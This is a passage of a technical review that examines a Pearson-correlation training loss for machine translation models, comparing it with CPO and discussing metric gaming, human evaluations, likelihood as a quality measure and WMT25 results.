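| Quality and varied wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved results in five of the six comparisons, and the worse result in the sixth was well within the margin of error. It also made the answers more varied with all three rewards. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards it had little effect, as one would expect if noise in the scores is the problem.

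CometKiwi's scores are also graded and noisy, and a strong model's sixteen translations of one sentence are often close in quality. The equivalent change is to replace the Pearson loss with its covariance version.

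## What the experiments show

The main evidence that training on score values produces a better language model comes from machine translation. Wu and colleagues' models improved clearly, and human raters noticed the improvement. It's harder to say why the models improved, because the Pearson loss differs from CPO, its main competitor, in more than its use of score values.

### The Pearson loss against CPO

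Wu and colleagues started from Tower and ALMA, two families of open language models specialised for translation. For each target language, they took 2,009 English sentences, collected 16 translations of each and scored them with CometKiwi-XXL. They trained one set of models with the Pearson loss and its supervised term, a second with CPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence, and a third with ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-scoring translation alone.

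The table gives average XCOMET scores for translation from English into nine languages, on the WMT24 test set with beam search.

| Tower model | Source of samples | Fine-tuning on the best | CPO | Pearson loss | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 0.8 |
| 13B | GPT-4o-mini | 86.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini | 86.5 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 0.8 |
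| 7B | the model itself | 85.6 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 1.2 |
| 13B | the model itself | 87.6 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | the model itself | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 1.6 |

The Pearson loss performed best every time. Fine-tuning on the best sample did much worse, so the supervised term alone can't explain the result.

By the thresholds of Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, a gap of 0.76 XCOMET points corresponds to 70% agreement with people, and a gap of 1.99 points corresponds to 90%. The Mistral model's 2.7-point gain over its starting point exceeds the 90% threshold, but only one of the six gains over CPO does.

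That one gain, 2.2 points at 13B, may be partly due to a poor CPO run. With GPT-4o-mini's samples, the 13B model trained with CPO did slightly worse than the 7B model, and on German and Portuguese CPO did worse than fine-tuning on the best sample. Wu and colleagues tried several learning rates for every method and reported the best result for each, but they report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

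With the two 7B models and GPT-4o-mini's samples, CPO achieved about 70% of the Pearson loss's gain over fine-tuning, using one comparison per sentence and no information about the size of the quality gap between the two outputs. When the models supplied their own samples, CPO achieved 60% of the gain for the ordinary 7B model, but only 11% for the Mistral model and none for the 13B model.

The ALMA results show the same pattern. For translation into English on the WMT22 test set, the Pearson loss scored 88.3 and CPO scored 87.9, although CPO did better from Czech and very slightly better from Icelandic. For translation out of English, Wu and colleagues report an average of 94.4 and a gain of 2.0 over CPO. But their scores for the five languages average 93.4, so the gain is about 1.0. The CPO model is ALMA-7B-R, from Xu and colleagues' original work, so the two methods also had different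 training data.

### Do the gains depend on the metric?

A model trained on a metric's scores can learn to score higher on that metric without translating better, which researchers call metric gaming. The metrics in these tests are closely related to the one that supplied the labels. CometKiwi-XL is a smaller version of CometKiwi-XXL. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, note that the 2022 versions of CometKiwi and COMET were trained on the same human ratings, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the other. Wu and colleagues also used XCOMET, their main metric, to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, although they did so on separate texts.

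The Mistral model was trained three times with the Pearson loss to check for gaming, each time with labels from a different metric. The table shows the gain over the starting model.

| Metric for testing | Trained on CometKiwi-XXL | Trained on XCOMET | Trained on COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | +3.5 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| XCOMET | +2.7 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| COMET | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

Every entry is positive. With fine-tuning on the best sample, seven of the nine entries were negative, and the other two, +0.3 and +0.1, were measured with the same metric used for training. Training on CometKiwi-XXL raised COMET more than training on COMET did, which should not have happened if gaming explained everything. Wu and colleagues think COMET is a weaker training signal because it rewards similarity to one reference translation and so undervalues good translations with different wording.

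The results still show some gaming of the metric. CometKiwi-XXL scores rose by 3.5 points when that metric supplied the labels, but by only 2.1 to 2.4 points when another metric did, so roughly 30 to 40% of the rise may be specific to CometKiwi-XXL.

A comparison with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training translations, suggests the same. The 7B model with the Pearson loss beat GPT-4o-mini by 4.3 points on CometKiwi-XXL, 2.7 on XCOMET and 0.1 on COMET. The lead is smaller on metrics further from the training signal. COMET's reliance on the reference translation could explain part of this, but it would be odd for a system to beat its teacher by so much on one metric and only match it on another if both measured only quality.

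CPO has the same problem, perhaps to a worse degree. Compared with the official instruction-tuned Tower model at 13B, CPO raised CometKiwi-XXL from 78.9 to 80.2 but lowered COMET from 83.4 to 83.0. The Pearson loss raised both scores, to 82.4 and 84.2.

### What human raters thought

Human ratings best address the worry about gaming. Wu and colleagues had bilingual speakers grade 200 translations from the Mistral model before and after training, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The raters did not know which model produced each translation.

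| Target language | Before | After | Better | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.77 | 5.49 | 106 | 32 | 62 |
| Russian | 4.79 | 5.21 | 93 | 44 | 63 |

Excluding ties, the trained model won 77% of the comparisons in Chinese and 68% in Russian. With 200 translations, these margins are too large to be due to chance. The number of perfect scores in Chinese rose from 67 to 137, mostly because translations with small or moderate errors became clean. But 23 of the 67 translations that were perfect before training scored lower afterwards, 18 of them by only one point.

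The method as a whole therefore improves translation according to human raters as well as a metric. But the raters compared the trained model only with its starting point, not with a CPO model, so the human study doesn't show whether the score values were responsible for the improvement.

### Beam search and the number of samples

A model whose likelihoods track quality should have less need of an external metric to choose among its outputs at inference time. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing beam search, with a beam size of five, with sampling many translations and keeping the one that CometKiwi-XXL scored highest. They evaluated the results with COMET to avoid using the same metric for selection and evaluation.

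Before training, beam search did worse than the best of 10 samples. After training with the Pearson loss, it roughly matched the best of 100. On CometKiwi-XL, the trained Mistral model came close to Tower-70B-v2, which has ten times as many parameters and used 100 samples per prompt. The Mistral model tied or led by 0.1 points on German and Chinese, and trailed by 0.6 on Spanish and Russian. Wu and colleagues estimate that the Mistral model is about 200 times faster, assuming that the larger model takes ten times as long per translation and generates 100 samples, compared with a beam of five.

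This is a large practical saving. But the comparison with best-of-100 doesn't include a CPO model, so any loss that makes good translations more likely and bad ones less likely might have produced much of the saving.

Another experiment varied the number of translations per sentence during training. CPO stopped improving at about 8 translations, while the Pearson loss kept improving up to 16. Wu and colleagues read this as support for modelling the whole set of likely translations.

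The result is informative but fits two explanations. CPO always trains on one pair, so extra samples only make that pair more extreme. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 8 samples are 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 16 are 3.5 apart. The Pearson loss trains on every translation, and going from 8 to 16 samples raises the number of pairs in a group from 28 to 120. A loss that uses only the order of the translations would get the same increase if it trained on all the pairs.

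### Too many differences at once

The Pearson loss differs from CPO in at least three ways: it uses all 16 translations, has a stopping point, and uses the sizes of the quality gaps. Any of these could have caused the gain.

The number of translations may well explain the difference in results between CPO and the Pearson loss. CPO used about 4,000 translations per target language, and the Pearson loss used about 32,000. In Zhao and colleagues' chat experiments, training DPO on all pairs per prompt instead of one raised a Mistral model's win rate by 11 points without using gap sizes.

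The next table arranges four losses so that each changes one thing from the row above it.

| Loss | Translations used | Has a stopping point | Uses gap sizes | Tested by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Bradley-Terry on all pairs | 16 | no | no | no |
| Pearson with ranks | 16 | yes | no | no |
| Pearson with scores | 16 | yes | yes | yes |

(All four would keep the supervised term for the best translation.) Wu and colleagues compared the first row with the last. They report no all-pairs or Plackett-Luce baseline, so the contribution of each step is unknown. Their claim that the method gains from the values of the scores is plausible, but the gain could also come from using 16 translations instead of two, and their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

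### The missing control

The third row of the table is the control that would settle the matter most cheaply. Sort the quality scores in each group and replace them with their ranks, counting up from 1 for the worst output. Ties share an average rank. With u for these ranks and tildes for standardised values, the loss is

$$L_{rank} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde z_i\, \tilde u_i$$

The log-likelihoods keep their values, so the loss is still differentiable. The change takes one line of code and leaves the samples, the batches, the supervised term and the damping in the gradient as they were.

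In the running example, the ranks of y1 to y4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1 under both A and B, so their correlation with the log-likelihoods is 0.83 under both. With the original scores, the correlation was 0.96 under A and 0.80 under B. The table shows which way each version moves the log-likelihoods.

| Translation | Scores, A | Scores, B | Ranks, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | +0.42 | +0.95 | +0.88 |
| y2 | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
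| y3 | −0.39 | −0.11 | −0.54 |
| y4 | +0.06 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

When the loss uses ranks, the target for y2 is a third of the way down from y1 to y4, regardless of y2's score. That target is too low under A, where y2 is almost as good as y1, and too high under B.

If models trained on ranks did as well as models trained on scores, the gains would come from using all 16 translations and from the shape of the loss. If they did worse, that would show that the sizes of the gaps between scores are useful for training. They could also do better, since ranks limit the influence of a single terrible translation.

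The difference between the two versions might be small. For a large group of scores that follow a bell curve, the correlation between the scores and their own ranks is about 0.98, so in most groups the two versions would train towards nearly the same targets. The targets differ more in groups with outliers. In the earlier group of sixteen, where fifteen translations score from 76 to 90 and one scores 10, the correlation is only 0.62. An experiment would therefore need several runs of each version to tell a real difference from noise, and reporting the results separately for groups with and without outliers would be useful. It would also need human raters to compare the two trained models directly, because a test with CometKiwi or related metrics would favour whichever version followed CometKiwi's distances more closely.

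Work on reward models hints that the order of outputs may be enough. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two outputs predicted how much people would like a language model tuned with it, at least as well as the reward model's Pearson correlation did. This is expected if the tuning uses only the order of the outputs, as DPO does, because the distances between rewards then don't affect the language model. The study tests ways to judge reward models, so it can't show how a correlation loss on likelihoods would perform.

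### Likelihood as a measure of quality

The Pearson loss is supposed to produce a model that can also grade translations. Wu and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 translations into German and about 1,000 into Russian, all with MQM scores from expert translators. The model's grade for each translation was the average log-likelihood it assigned per token.

For German, ordinary fine-tuning on the best samples raised the Spearman correlation with the experts from around 51.5 to 54.0 points (out of 100) as the amount of data grew, but the correlation didn't improve for all languages. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but barely changed the correlation. The Pearson loss improved both the translations and the correlation, and the 13B model's likelihood agreed with the experts better than CometKiwi did.

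The test pools many sentences. The loss does nothing to make likelihoods comparable across sentences, but they turned out to be comparable enough.

The model beat the 2022 version of CometKiwi, according to Wu and Monz, but its training labels came from the much larger 2023 version, which makes the result less surprising. Wu and colleagues give no such figure for a model trained with CPO, so the role of the score values is again unclear.

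A high likelihood can also mean that a translation is bland. *The Benefits of Being Uncertain* (2025) describes a flawed translation that improved after a prompt supplied useful information. Its COMET score rose by 0.15, but its perplexity also rose, which means its average log-likelihood fell. This is a single illustrative example and involved no correlation training. The same paper finds that perplexity is a more useful signal for languages with little training data.

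The more serious problem is that the model favors its own translations, which Wu and Monz noticed while preparing their entry for the evaluation task at the WMT 2025 conference. They compare this to how language models favor their own writing when used as judges, and suspect that it affects most metrics that rely on a model's confidence. Because they had also entered the same model as a translator, they expected the official test to be especially hard for it.

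A model that ranks competing translation systems has to leave out its own translations, because it tends to favor them. This bias does no harm when the model looks for weak spots in another system's output. It is a partial problem when a user wants the model to flag its own errors. If the bias raised every grade by the same amount, the worst translations would still rank lowest, but the model would still grade a confident mistake as a good translation.

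Lavie and colleagues, who ran the task, judged metrics on single segments by whether they ranked translations of the same source correctly, with an adjustment for ties. Matching the sizes of the gaps between translations barely affects a metric's score under this method. Three older metrics that compare a translation with a reference, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, filled the top three rank clusters, which surprised the organisers. Metrics based on large language models did best at ranking whole systems.

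### The translation entry at WMT25

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2025) used the Pearson loss to train Gemma-3-12B on translations of the test's own source texts. GPT-4o-mini translated each text 16 times, and CometKiwi-XXL scored the translations. The trained model then translated the same texts with beam search. The team had no access to the reference translations, but because the model had trained on the test's source texts, the results don't show how it would do on new ones. They acknowledge that the approach would not suit a live translation service, which would have to retrain for each new batch.

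Their paper compares the model with eleven other systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and the best of GPT-4o-mini's 16 translations as chosen by CometKiwi-XXL. The table shows in how many of the 14 translation directions the new model did better.

| Metric | Ahead of all other systems | Ahead of GPT-4o-mini's best |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 11 | 11 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 4 | 5 |
| COMET | 2 | not reported |

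Wu, Meng and colleagues admit that some metric gaming is present, but argue that the comparison with GPT-4o-mini's best translations is still fair. They reason that a model that simply memorised those translations could at most equal them, so any higher score must reflect a real improvement. But a model can also game a metric without memorising. After seeing 16 scored translations of every text, it can learn which features generally raise CometKiwi scores, and then produce translations that score higher than any of the 16 without necessarily being better.

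The results are less favourable on COMET, which uses a reference. Of the two first places, in Russian and Italian, only the Russian one is clear. The Italian one probably means nothing, because the organisers deliberately produced no Italian references, according to Lavie and colleagues, and every system's COMET score for Italian is below 47, while most scores for other languages are above 75.

COMET scores were higher than the untrained Gemma model's in eight of the nine directions that have both a reference and a score for Gemma. In the ninth, Serbian, COMET fell from 74.1 to 67.7, while CometKiwi-XL rose from 58.2 to 65.4, the highest of any system. A possible cause is that Serbian has two alphabets and the task required Cyrillic. A metric without a reference might not penalize the wrong alphabet, but one that compares the output with a Cyrillic reference may well do so. Wu, Meng and colleagues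 don't discuss this. The two metrics are from the same family, yet they moved more than six points in opposite directions, so CometKiwi-XL alone would have suggested that Serbian had improved.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), by the organisers, warns that its automatic metrics may favour systems that use a metric to choose among their own translations. Training on a metric's scores carries a similar risk. The human evaluation bore out the organisers' warning for the leading system, Shy-hunyuan-MT. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that it came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse than the top systems with human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs.

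Both WMT25 papers come from the University of Amsterdam group that devised the method, so neither is an independent replication. Like the original experiments, they leave open whether the Pearson loss was essential or whether another loss on the same translations would have done as well.
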